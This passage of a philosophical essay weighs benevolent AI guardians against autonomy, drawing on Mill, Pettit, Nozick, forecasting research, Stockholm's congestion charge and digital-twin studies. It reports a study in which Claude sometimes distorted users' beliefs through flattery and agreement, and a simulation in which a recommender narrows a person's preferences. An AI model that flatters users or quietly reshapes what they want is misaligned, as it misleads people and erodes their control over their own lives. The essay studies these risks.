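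Most of this argument would not apply to a guardian that really did know better. Mill exempted children from his principle and, notoriously, whole societies he considered backward, where he thought despotism was legitimate if it aimed at the people's improvement. If an AI were as far above adults as adults are above apes, everyone could fall into the exempt group. However, the exemption is for people who are learning to govern themselves. It might cover Goertzel's AI nanny, but it doesn't cover a permanent arrangement like the one Scaltsas describes.

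Part of the argument from knowledge still holds. People often find out what they want by choosing, trying the result and changing their minds. Someone who can't decide between nursing and carpentry may have no settled preference for a guardian to detect. The guardian could predict that she'd be happier as a nurse, but she might care about something other than happiness.

Mill also held that judgment, like a muscle, improves with use, and the loss of cognitive ability after early retirement gives this some empirical support. He allowed that someone might be guided along a good path without exercising their judgment, but asked "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" A wise guardian, though, would leave people plenty of decisions for practice, including some that they will get wrong. By Mill's standards, the best guardian might hardly interfere at all, but it would still be the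 one deciding how much to interfere.

Mill's remaining arguments don't depend on who knows best. He wrote that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another would be better in itself. This convinces people who think autonomy is good in itself, but not hedonists. He also wanted societies to try many ways of living so that they could learn from the results. A guardian that already knew what was good for people wouldn't need these experiments. But if it was wrong about something, the mistake would affect everybody at once, and there might be nobody living differently enough to reveal it.

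Mill thought that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up. By the same reasoning, the population in Scaltsas's vote could let a guardian govern for as long as it liked, but couldn't give up its right to end the arrangement.

### Conly's defence of coercion

Mill thought a bystander could rightly stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The American philosopher Sarah Conly thinks many everyday choices are like stepping onto that bridge. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she draws on decades of psychological research suggesting that people are overoptimistic, give too little weight to the future and stick with whatever they are already doing. A smoker typically wants a long and healthy life, but smokes anyway. Warnings don't work very well, so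 Conly would ban cigarettes.

She would allow coercion only if it prevents people from acting against their own long-term goals, it works, its benefits exceed its costs, and it is the most efficient way of getting the result. She rejects the idea that this is disrespectful. Everyone, including legislators, reasons badly in predictable ways, so a law that takes this into account doesn't single anyone out as inferior.

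A nearly infallible guardian would meet the last three conditions far more easily than a government does. The first condition, which lets a guardian choose people's means but not their ends, is the difficult one. An elderly man who won't use a walking frame may be misjudging the risk of a fall, or he may prefer a year of walking unaided to three years with the frame. Software that infers his long-term goals from his behaviour has to decide which behaviour to count as a mistake. A system built on a firm idea of the good life could class almost any inconvenient wish as an error about means.

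Conly's examples are also single, public laws that a legislature can repeal. A ban on cigarettes affects only smoking, while a guardian could apply the same reasoning to the smoker's breakfast, friends and bedtime. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. A smoker who asks his phone to block cigarette purchases is receiving consented guidance. Conly argues that technocratic imposition can be justified too, and the argument is reasonably persuasive about cigarettes but gets weaker as the decisions become more personal.

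### The kindly master and the off switch

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a different objection, which would apply even if the guardian never made a mistake or gave an order. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Pettit argues that the slave is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he chose, a condition he calls domination. The slave has to hope that the master stays kind, and he has a reason to keep him in a good mood.

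Pettit argues that interference doesn't always involve domination. Suppose a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. When she refuses him the key that evening, she is interfering, but on his terms. On this view, interference is domination when the person subject to it doesn't control it, so a guardian that people didn't control would dominate them even if its judgment were perfect.

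One reply is that an AI guardian with fixed goals, unlike a human master, would have no moods and could not turn cruel. If that were certain, living under it might be closer to living under the laws of physics than under a master. But its subjects would have to be certain of this, and somebody would have had to set its goals. Andon Labs, for example, could take an afternoon to replace the model that manages its shop, so the staff would depend on the company's goodwill even if every model were kind.

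Another objection, from the philosopher Thomas Simpson, is that Pettit's standard is too demanding. A large enough group of one's fellow citizens could always band together and interfere, so by that standard perhaps nobody is free. This seems right to some extent, but unlike citizens, a system that already runs the robots and the cameras would not have to organise first.

An obvious safeguard is a right to switch the guardian off, which would make people something like its employers, who keep the system because they want it. How much this helps depends on who controls the switch. If switching it off takes a majority vote, people in the minority are subject to both the system and their neighbours. If each person can opt out alone, Goertzel's AI nanny can't prevent people from building dangerous technology, because those who want to build it are among the most likely to opt out.

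The switch also has to work when someone wants to use it. The Colorado customers whose thermostats locked during a heatwave had previously been able to override them. If a guardian could block the switch but chooses not to, people are again relying on its goodwill. Using the switch must not ruin them either. A wife with no income of her own has a legal right to leave but may be unable to support herself if she does, and a town whose food, heating and hospitals all run on one system would be in a similar position. The town would have to keep paying people who know how to run these services, even while the guardian did the work better.

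Pettit would probably consider even a reliable switch insufficient, because he wants people to share control of power continuously. A slave with one chance to escape has a master until he takes it. Many small powers would work better, such as a right to refuse a particular decision, to have a person reconsider it, or to move to a different system. Oxford's patients have such a power over one part of their lives, since they can swap the camera for a nurse at any time.

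### Banks's Minds and human significance

Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture describe a guardian society that many readers would like to join. The Culture is a vast, rich civilisation in which superintelligent machines called Minds run the spaceships and artificial worlds. Its human citizens live for centuries, lack nothing, mostly do as they like and can leave.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superhuman AI, objects to the society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent AIs called Minds are in charge. In his essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he argues that the humans have become hangers-on, because the Minds can handle anything important better than they can. He compares the humans with the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who are supposedly the heroes while the lion Aslan does the real work. Yudkowsky thinks beings with human emotions shouldn't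 have to compete directly with superintelligences. Either the superintelligences should stay out of the competition, or the less intelligent beings need different emotions, so that they don't mind being overshadowed.

In Iain M. Banks's novel *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks the Mind, the AI that runs his world, whether it could write a piece as good as his own, in his style. It says it could. When he asks what the point of his composing is, the Mind replies with a story about mountaineers who struggle for days to reach a summit and find people there who flew up for a picnic. The climbers knew about the aircraft when they set out, but they wanted to climb.

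Chess partly supports Banks's view. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and people still play, follow tournaments and admire champions. However, organisers ban computer help, which fits Yudkowsky's suggestion to keep superior minds from competing with people. This works for chess because the value is in the playing. A doctor's work matters because her patients need her, and if a machine treats them better, restoring that significance would mean letting some of them suffer.

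Very few people today discover a cure or settle the fate of a civilisation, so this loss would fall hardest on a minority with unusually important work. Most people matter mainly to their families, friends and colleagues, and a guardian needn't take that away. Whether it would depends partly on its design. In another essay, *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky suggests that it may be better to improve the rules of the world, in ways people can understand and plan around, than to add a powerful helper who keeps intervening. Schulz's finding that retirement home residents did well when they merely knew the visiting times is modest evidence that understandable rules matter.

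### Institutions nobody chose, and choices a guardian could add

Defenders of a guardian can point out that people already live under powers they never agreed to, since nobody chooses the country, legal system or language they are born into. David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He compared it to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he would drown if he left. Goertzel, who describes himself as a rebel who hates bosses, thinks human nature makes government necessary, though he finds it offensive. He argues that dangerous technology now makes an AI nanny necessary for similar reasons.

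This does show that living under an unchosen power isn't enough by itself to ruin a life. Millions of people live contentedly under governments they voted against. But the people who govern must live under the same laws as everyone else, can lose office and need many others to co-operate. Governments are also fairly inefficient, which leaves much of citizens' lives unsupervised. An AI guardian would have none of these weaknesses, some of which benefit citizens.

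The more constructive reply is that a good system can give people more to choose from. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) formalizes this idea using the economist Amartya Sen's theory of capabilities. In this theory, a person's characteristics and her society determine what she can do with her resources, and her freedom is the set of lives she could lead as a result. For example, a two-storey house gives safe shelter to someone with strong legs. If her legs weaken, the set of lives open to her shrinks even though the house is the same, and a device that gets her safely upstairs expands it again.

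By this measure, the sensors that help Heather White stay out of a care home give her freedom, even though they monitor her. London and Heidari add that help must serve plans that matter to the person herself. They don't measure every part of a life on one scale, and they hold that people have a claim to a basic minimum in each part, so a guardian couldn't make up for keeping someone indoors by supplying better films. They also contrast meaningful benefit with unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination, so extra options don't excuse everything else a system does. Pettit's kindly master would still dominate his slave if he gave him a library and a horse.

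### A formula for preserving agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, try to turn this concern into something a machine could calculate. They define agency as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to wellbeing, and divide it into two parts taken from Pettit. "Non-domination" means having several valuable goals to choose from, and "non-limitation" means being able to achieve the goal one picks. Their definition of non-domination is looser than Pettit's, since a slave with a generous master could meet it.

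In their model, a person has a list of goals g₁, g₂ and so on, all of which promote wellbeing. A function f gives each goal a value that reflects both how good it is for her and how able she is to achieve it. Her agency is the sum:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + …

When an AI considers an action, it predicts each goal's value afterwards and adds them up again with weights:

K′ = U₁ × f(g₁ afterwards) + U₂ × f(g₂ afterwards) + …

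The weight U is 1 if the goal's value has not fallen. Otherwise it is ζ, a number meant to penalise the loss and stop a big gain in one goal from justifying the complete loss of another. For each action, an agency-preserving system would add how well people would judge it to its effect on agency, sum this over everyone affected, and choose the action with the highest total.

As written, the formula doesn't penalize the complete loss of an option. Suppose a woman's career has a value of 10 and her music 6, so her agency is 16. The system proposes a job that raises the value of her career to 18 but makes music impossible, reducing its value to 0. The penalty is multiplied by the music's remaining value, so it has no effect however severe it is. Her agency becomes 18, and the job counts as an improvement. Multiplying the penalty by the amount lost would fix this, and is probably closer to what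 Mitelut and colleagues intended.

The simulations by Mitelut and colleagues give a better reason to worry. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options with equal long-run rewards, while random outside influences shift how much she values each. Over 10,000 choices, she keeps using all four. Then an AI that is truthful and knows what she values starts recommending the option it rates highest. Each recommendation raises the value she places on that option by 1/200 of the random influence, and she ends up choosing one option almost every time. With a hard limit on how far the AI can shift any value, her choices stay varied.

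This is a toy model, and the result follows from its assumptions, because a small push in a constant direction eventually outweighs larger pushes that cancel out. Real people get bored and have friends who disagree with them. But the model shows how a system that aims only to give people what they want could narrow what they want, without lying or giving orders. At the end of the simulation, the woman is getting what she prefers, so the AI can report that she is satisfied.

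The proposed remedy still leaves much of the judgment to AI. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to evaluate effects on agency, because people can lose control without noticing. They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical starting point for a list of goals that promote wellbeing, but something has to decide what else belongs on it. An AI that kept everyone's approved options open would be less intrusive than one that picked among them, though it would still be a guardian.

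### Would you plug in?

A guardian might keep people satisfied, and Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard test of whether satisfaction is enough. He described it in 1974 and again in 1989, when he asked readers whether they would plug into a machine for life if it could give them any experience they wanted, from writing a great poem to being loved. They would forget that they had plugged in. Most readers refuse, and philosophers long took this to show that people care about more than how life feels, and that hedonism must be false.

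In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine that they had spent their lives so far in such a machine, then asked whether they would like to leave. He told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The table's percentages for these three versions come from The Chronicle of Higher Education, and its other two figures come from *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013).

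| Question | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Would you plug in? (Nozick's version) | 84% |
| Would you unplug? Nothing said about real life | 54% |
| Would you unplug? Real life is in prison | 13% |
| Would you unplug? Real life is as a rich artist | 50% |
| Should a stranger, who has already spent half his life in the machine, stay connected? | 45% |

If people cared only about reality, they should choose it about as often when they start inside the machine as when they start outside. De Brigard attributes the difference to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger who had already divided his time equally between the machine and reality, and a small majority chose the machine.

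The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives 13% as the share of students who would unplug in the reversed experiment. That figure comes from the version in which unplugging leads to a maximum-security prison, and Weijers notes that it represents three students out of 24. Preferring a pleasant illusion to prison is little evidence about the value of reality. A better comparison is the version in which 54% would have given up the only life they knew for one they knew nothing about. This result suggests that status quo bias accounts for part, but not all, of the original result. Some of the reluctance to unplug is also sensible, since, as another critic, Basil Smith, pointed out, it means losing every friend one has.

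Weijers's study also contains a small test of whether real autonomy matters more to people than the feeling of it. In 2011, Weijers told students that the stranger made autonomous decisions inside the machine, and just over 60% thought the stranger should connect. In a later version, the stranger only felt as if he made them, and the share was 55%. Mill would expect a drop, but this one is small enough to be chance, and the two versions had different students.

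Unlike an experience machine, a guardian provides real friends and meals, but status quo bias can still affect how people judge it. People asked today will probably reject rule by a guardian partly because it's unfamiliar, and people who grew up under one would reject its removal for the same reason. Both majorities could be sincere, so neither vote would show which life is better.

Some philosophers avoid the problem by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one inside the experience machine. The equivalent here would be to compare two equally contented women, one of whom runs her own life while a guardian runs the other's. Anyone who thinks the first woman is better off is not a hedonist. The encyclopedia reports that more than 90% of people in one such study of the machine favoured the real life, but the researcher hadn't let them answer that the two were equally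 good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral views influence such judgments, since only the real life does other people some good.

### Happy to hand over

There is now some evidence about satisfaction from real use of AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on Anthropic's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's.

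They don't count every kind of deference as harmful. A driver who relies on GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars, for example, has lost nothing that matters to her values. But they hold that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering her, "however well-intentioned".

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, which employs two of the paper's four authors, estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had the potential to seriously distort a user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgments and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild cases occurred in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% were moderate or severe cases according to the paper, and 9.5% according to the company's own chart. Some users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a partner, with instructions on when to send them.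 A few asked whether to shower or eat first.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when the transcript suggested that the user had acted on the AI's judgment against their own values, but it was still above average when the user had apparently adopted false beliefs.

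The ratings have limits. Only some users give them, each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. Approval fell among people who acted partly because the researchers often identified those cases by expressions of regret. Claude was also far from the ideal guardian. When it distorted people's beliefs, it most often did so by flattering and agreeing with them, an error a wiser system wouldn't make.

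Still, the study shows that people's approval at the time is poor evidence of how well they are doing. A hedonist can accept this, since some of these users apparently lost money, damaged their relationships or suffered in their health, and such losses make people less happy. Users who stayed pleased with a false belief are a harder case for anyone who thinks welfare is just satisfaction, at least if the belief never causes them trouble. They are in a minor version of Nozick's experience machine, and hardly anyone would say that is good for them.

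The finding also matters for building a guardian. Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores answers by such preferences on 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from an AI. Selecting the highest-scored answers made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. Training on approval alone could easily produce a system that disempowers people whenever they enjoy it. If developers train on something else, they must decide what is good for people, and the result depends on whether they are right.

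Anthropic stresses in its summary that users mostly weren't being manipulated. They asked what to do, and Claude told them. An AI guardian could gain power in the same way, as people hand over a great many ordinary tasks, such as setting a rota, heating a flat or checking on a patient at night, without ever agreeing to be governed.

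## Forecasts of how people will react, checked against what happened

People who hand one ordinary task after another to an AI system expect to like the result, and a benevolent system makes a similar prediction whenever it decides something for them. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting, and they test it by comparing how people expect to feel about an event with how they report feeling afterward. The best tests concern break-ups, refused promotions, photographs and a road charge, not life under an AI manager.

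### Break-ups and refused promotions

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked more than 500 students at the University of Texas at Austin how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and single students predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. In another study, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post. The researchers compared these forecasts with reports from people who had been through the events.

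| Event | Happiness people expected | Happiness people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up within the past two months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship, up to six months old | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Tenure refused, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure refused, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Tenure granted, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 |

People expected a break-up or a refusal to hurt much more than it seemed to. Students who had been through a break-up were about as happy as those who never had. Forecasts about new relationships were nearly exact.

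Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people have a kind of psychological immune system. People who lose a partner or a job find reasons why the partner was wrong for them or the job was not much good. This works best when they don't notice themselves doing it, so they leave it out of their forecasts. When forecasting, people also concentrate on the event and forget that friends, work and meals will carry on.

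The forecasts and the reports came from different people, which weakens the comparison. Some of the students had presumably ended the relationship themselves. Only seven of the professors who replied had been refused tenure in the previous five years, and the unhappiest may not have returned the questionnaire.

*Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) describes another experiment from this research, in which people received an unflattering assessment of their personality. They were less upset if it came from a computer than if it came from a clinician, presumably because a computer's assessment is easier to dismiss. People who only imagined receiving the assessment expected to be equally upset by both. The Minecraft workers whose AI manager cut their pay also reacted mildly. So people may overestimate how much a harsh judgment from an AI would hurt, at least when they don't take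 its judgment very seriously.

### A dispute over what the question means

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that part of the error in such forecasts comes from how researchers ask. Before the 2008 American presidential election, they asked 394 students to predict how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9.

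In the days after Obama's victory, half the students rated how happy they felt in general, and the McCain supporters among them were far happier than they had predicted. The other half rated how happy they felt about the result, and the McCain supporters in that group were about as unhappy as they had predicted. Among all the students, forecasts correlated with later feelings at 0.89 for the question about the election and 0.30 for the general one.

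Most forecasting studies ask people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general". In a follow-up to an election study, about three quarters of the people asked this question said they took it to mean how they would feel when they thought about the election. In an experiment on exam grades, students who did worse than expected overestimated their unhappiness by 1.9 points under the usual wording. When the researchers first asked separately about the grade, the error fell to 0.6 points.

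Levine and colleagues combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. They measured forecasting error in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The error was 0.80 when researchers asked people how they felt in general after a delay, and about zero when they asked how people felt about the event itself straight afterwards.

Wilson and Gilbert, who both worked on the original studies, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Levine, Lench and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) with a new experiment in which people read a newspaper article about a child's death. Forecasters expected to rate their bad feelings 4.9 out of 9. Readers reported 4.3 immediately afterwards, but 2.9 after watching a neutral video for two minutes.

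Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. They disagree about how well people predict how they will feel when they think about the event. PsyPost's *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results* reports that Heather Lench, one of Levine's co-authors, found the same overestimate in a later election.

A man who says he would hate having an AI boss could be right that he hates it whenever he thinks about it, and still have mostly ordinary days. Felix Carson found working for Luna repugnant even though Luna was lenient, and a survey of his general mood might have suggested that he was exaggerating. For a hedonist, it matters how often he has the thought, while on the desire theory he is living in a way he doesn't want, however seldom he thinks about it.

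People may adapt to an AI boss more slowly than to a loss that is over, such as a break-up, because a manager that messages its staff at midnight keeps reminding them that it is there. Forecasting studies mostly deal with single events, so they don't show whether this is true.

### Photographs that students could not exchange

Gilbert and Ebert taught 64 Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student printed two pictures that mattered to them, gave one to the researchers and kept the other. Some could change their minds during the next few days, but the rest had to stick with their choice.

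Students whose choice was final came to like their print more, relative to the one they had given up, than students who could still swap. The difference remained about a week after the swapping deadline. Only one student asked to swap, so the others gained little from the option, and it apparently made them less likely to grow fond of their print. A separate group, asked to predict their feelings, did not expect the option to make any difference.

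Gilbert and Ebert then let 60 other students pick a free art poster and told them only afterwards whether they could exchange it, so that knowing the choice was final could not make anyone choose more carefully. Fifteen minutes later, those who could not exchange their poster ranked it higher than before, and those who could exchange it did not. Again, forecasters expected no such effect. When the researchers described both versions to 89 more students, 66% preferred the one that allowed exchanges, although its participants had been less satisfied.

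Reactance theory predicts that people resent losing an option, and these results suggest that the resentment may fade once the loss is final. People may therefore be sincere both when they object loudly to a system that nobody can leave and when they later report being content with it.

This result is uncomfortable because, if exits make people less satisfied, a benevolent designer might remove them as a kindness. But the students chose between two pictures they had taken and liked enough to print, which differs from growing fond of a system that someone else chose. The researchers also measured how much students liked a photograph, not how happy they were, and each group had about a dozen students.

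Gilbert and Ebert themselves think the freedom to change is valuable when people know little beforehand and could make a dreadful mistake, as when choosing a job, a home or a spouse. Choosing an AI guardian is such a case. The freedom to leave also protects people who never use it, because a provider who can lose them has a reason to treat them well.

The contentment of people who cannot leave a system is also poor evidence that the system is good, since they would probably become somewhat more content under a mediocre one too. Surveys of people who can leave are skewed for the opposite reason, because the unhappiest have gone. These two effects can work against each other, as they may have in marriage. Gilbert and Ebert cite the psychologist David Myers, who noted that easier divorce should have raised the average happiness of the couples who stayed together. It fell instead, and he suggested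 this was because marriages had come to feel changeable.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began a trial that charged cars for crossing the boundary of the inner city. The trial ended in July, and the city voted on the charge seven weeks later. The charge became permanent in August 2007. Pollsters asked residents about it before, during and after the trial, so early opinion can be compared with later opinion.

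| When | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Just before the trial | 43% |
| Last poll during the trial | 54% |
| Referendum, September 2006 | 53% |
| 2007 | 65% |
| 2011 | About 70% |
| 2013 | 72% |

The figures for the start of the trial and the referendum come from Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020). The last poll of the trial comes from Access Magazine (2016), which puts the referendum vote at 52%. The rows are not strictly comparable, because that poll covered the wider region and was about the experiment, while the referendum was about keeping the charge.

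Stockholm residents saw benefits from congestion pricing. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* describes the fall in congestion as enormous and says that opinion shifted quickly once the trial began. TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide* adds that the feared harm to shops did not appear. Support among people who regularly pay the charge rose from a low of 15% to 53%, so the shift in opinion was not confined to cyclists and bus passengers.

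Yet Eliasson (2014), in *The role of attitude structures, direct experience and framing*, concludes that the usual explanations do not account for the change in attitudes to the charge. Residents hardly noticed much of the change in their own behaviour and views. About three quarters of the fall in car trips, and more than half of the change in attitudes, did not show up when people later described how they had changed. Eliasson thinks that politicians and the public came to see the charge differently.

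Press coverage may have contributed to this change in opinion, or it may have followed it. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* found that the share of negative articles did not change dramatically during the trial, but that the share of positive articles grew as the share of neutral ones fell.

Habit is another explanation. Eliasson and Jonsson (2011), in *The unexpected "yes"*, see Stockholm as support for the view that people accept road charges once they are familiar with them. The International Transport Forum's *Swedish congestion charges long term effects* mentions status quo bias. But the charge had been off for seven weeks on the day of the referendum, so voters who preferred things as they were should have voted no. Habit fits the growth in support after 2007 better than it fits the referendum result.

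Resignation has the same difficulty as an explanation. Drivers might stop objecting to something they can't change, as the students did with their photographs. But in 2006 they could still vote the charge down, and support had already risen. Resignation may have added to support later, once no party wanted to abolish the charge, though drivers who had merely given up might be expected to tell pollsters that they didn't care.

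The 2005 polls were a bad forecast of how people would feel about Stockholm's congestion charge, and a government that had trusted them would have dropped a policy that most residents came to support. But a government could defend almost any policy by predicting that people will come to support it. Stockholm's later approval is more convincing because residents saw the city with and without the charge before they voted. They did not choose the trial, though. A small Green party forced it through in return for supporting the national government, although the city's mayor had promised not to introduce a charge.

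### Simulated people

A designer could simulate people instead of asking them. A "digital twin" is a language model that plays a particular person, using what that person has said about themselves. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) proposes simulating whole populations to predict how they will respond to public policies such as congestion charges.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made digital twins of 1,784 people by giving a language model each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then had the model answer the questions in 19 new studies as that person. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms.

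They measured accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This makes weak predictions look better than they are, because even random answers score 0.63 on average. Correlation is a stricter measure because it is high only if people who answer higher than others have twins that also answer higher than other twins.

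| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A model with 14 facts such as age, sex and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A model with all the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of answers about a person were only 0.002 more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra answers did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, which means the twins could account for about 4% of the differences between people (0.197 squared).

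The twins did better at predicting averages, though not well. Their average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that averaging the answers of ten real people would give about the same error. A poll of a hundred people would be much more accurate, and fairly cheap compared with building an AI-managed town.

*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a more encouraging result. Simulations based on two-hour interviews and surveys matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 72.8% of the time. When the same people retook it two weeks later, they repeated their answers 79.5% of the time. Peng and colleagues point out that the interviews may have covered some of the same topics as the questions. Guessing the most common American answer to each question would also produce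 many matches, without any insight into the individual.

Work from 2026 mostly reaches similar conclusions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that a richer description of a person does not make the imitation faithful. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that digital twins give much less varied answers than people do. On a psychiatric ward, a simulation with that fault might correctly predict that most patients would sleep better with a camera, but fail to predict that one woman would move her mattress into the bathroom to get away from it. The formula for predicting comfort in buildings is also much better at averages than at individuals, but the worst result of its errors is usually a cold office.

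Twins may also be too rational. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), they responded to classic tests of human judgment less like people than like Homo economicus, the rational agent of economics textbooks. In the laboratory, people gave up a sixth of the value of a gamble to keep control of it. Such a twin probably would not, so it might approve of a manager that real people would resent.

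*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) concludes that models can reproduce a group's overall behaviour without reproducing how its members decide. That may be good enough for forecasts in familiar conditions, but it is much less reliable for predicting the effects of a change such as introducing an AI manager. Better models may well close part of the gap, but real trials would still be needed to show that they had.

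### Preferences that the system has shaped

Even if a model could predict everyone's answers perfectly, it would be predicting how people judge the system after living under it, and by then the system would have influenced what they want.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. The fox's tastes change without his choosing or noticing it. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, and with learning from experience. Someone who has tried city and country life and prefers the country will usually still prefer it when a city flat becomes available, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

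This gives a rough test for a managed person who says she never wanted to plan her own meals. She could take over the planning for a while, with help if she has lost the habit, and then choose whether to continue. If she chooses to stop, her contentment is more convincing. The test works only where someone can restore the option, and the result is harder to interpret the longer she has gone without practice.

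The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to injustice. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks in an Indian kiln. Women there earned less than men and could not expect promotion, but Jayamma did not protest because she saw this as how things were. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction is a poor guide to justice. She proposes judging societies by a list of what people are able to do and be, including control over their environment.

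Many disabled people say their lives go well, and others explain this away as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes objected in 2009 that adapting to circumstances is not necessarily a mistake, and that calling it one assumes the circumstances are bad, which is the point in dispute. Similarly, it would be unfair to dismiss all contented people under an AI system as deceived, though their contentment doesn't prove that they are living well.

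Even if a researcher recorded every preference before and after the system arrived, and found that people disliked it beforehand and liked it later, she would still have to decide which preferences to count.

### Changes that nobody can value beforehand

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that ordinary decision-making fails for some choices, such as whether to become a vampire or have a first child. People who have not had such an experience can't know what it is like, and it may change what they care about. They therefore can't use imagination to work out how much they will value the outcome. Paul suggests they can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they will become.

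Growing old under an AI that makes most decisions might be transformative in this sense. A woman of thirty can imagine a week without decisions, but she probably can't imagine being someone who has made none for twenty years.

Richard Pettigrew argues that a person can decide whether to accept a new life without knowing how it will feel. She can treat the value of the experience as one more uncertain fact and use evidence from people like her. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 70% of similar people rate the new life at 8 and 30% rate it at 2. Its expected value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, so if she rates her present life at 5, she should accept.

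This seems a good answer for parenthood, since there are billions of parents to ask. Paul worries that a person who decides by such statistics has stopped choosing from her own point of view. A guardian raises a more practical problem, because nobody has lived under one. The first people who did would supply the evidence, and their ratings would come from preferences the guardian had helped to form.

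### Predictions that people hear about

People can also react to the forecast. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published prediction about a crowd can often be correct even if people change their behaviour after reading it.

Suppose a care home's software announces what share of residents, p, will attend an exercise class. Some residents stay away when they expect a crowd, so the share who come is 0.9 − 0.5p. If the software announces 70%, only 55% come. If it announces 60%, exactly 60% come. As long as attendance changes smoothly with the announced share, at least one announcement will come true.

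If a resident wants to prove the software wrong about a yes-or-no choice, no prediction it announces to her can be right, however much data it has. She will stay in her room if it predicts that she will come, and come if it predicts that she won't. The software can predict her choice correctly only if she doesn't find out about the prediction, and then she can't object to a decision based on it.

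Acting on a wrong prediction can also make it look correct. If the software predicts that someone dislikes singing and stops inviting them to singing events, they won't attend, and its records will support the prediction. Occasionally inviting people to things the software predicts they won't enjoy would expose some of these mistakes.

### What a small trial can show

A trial lets people judge a system from experience instead of guessing, as Stockholm's did. If participants can leave, a bad forecast does less damage, because anyone who turns out to hate the system can go home. Departures are also useful evidence, provided the researchers keep following the people who leave. The researchers should ask participants how they feel in general and how they feel about the system, then ask again after handing back some of the decisions it had taken over. They also need a plan for ending the trial,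 because stopping it can do harm, as the decline of Schulz's retirement home residents suggests.

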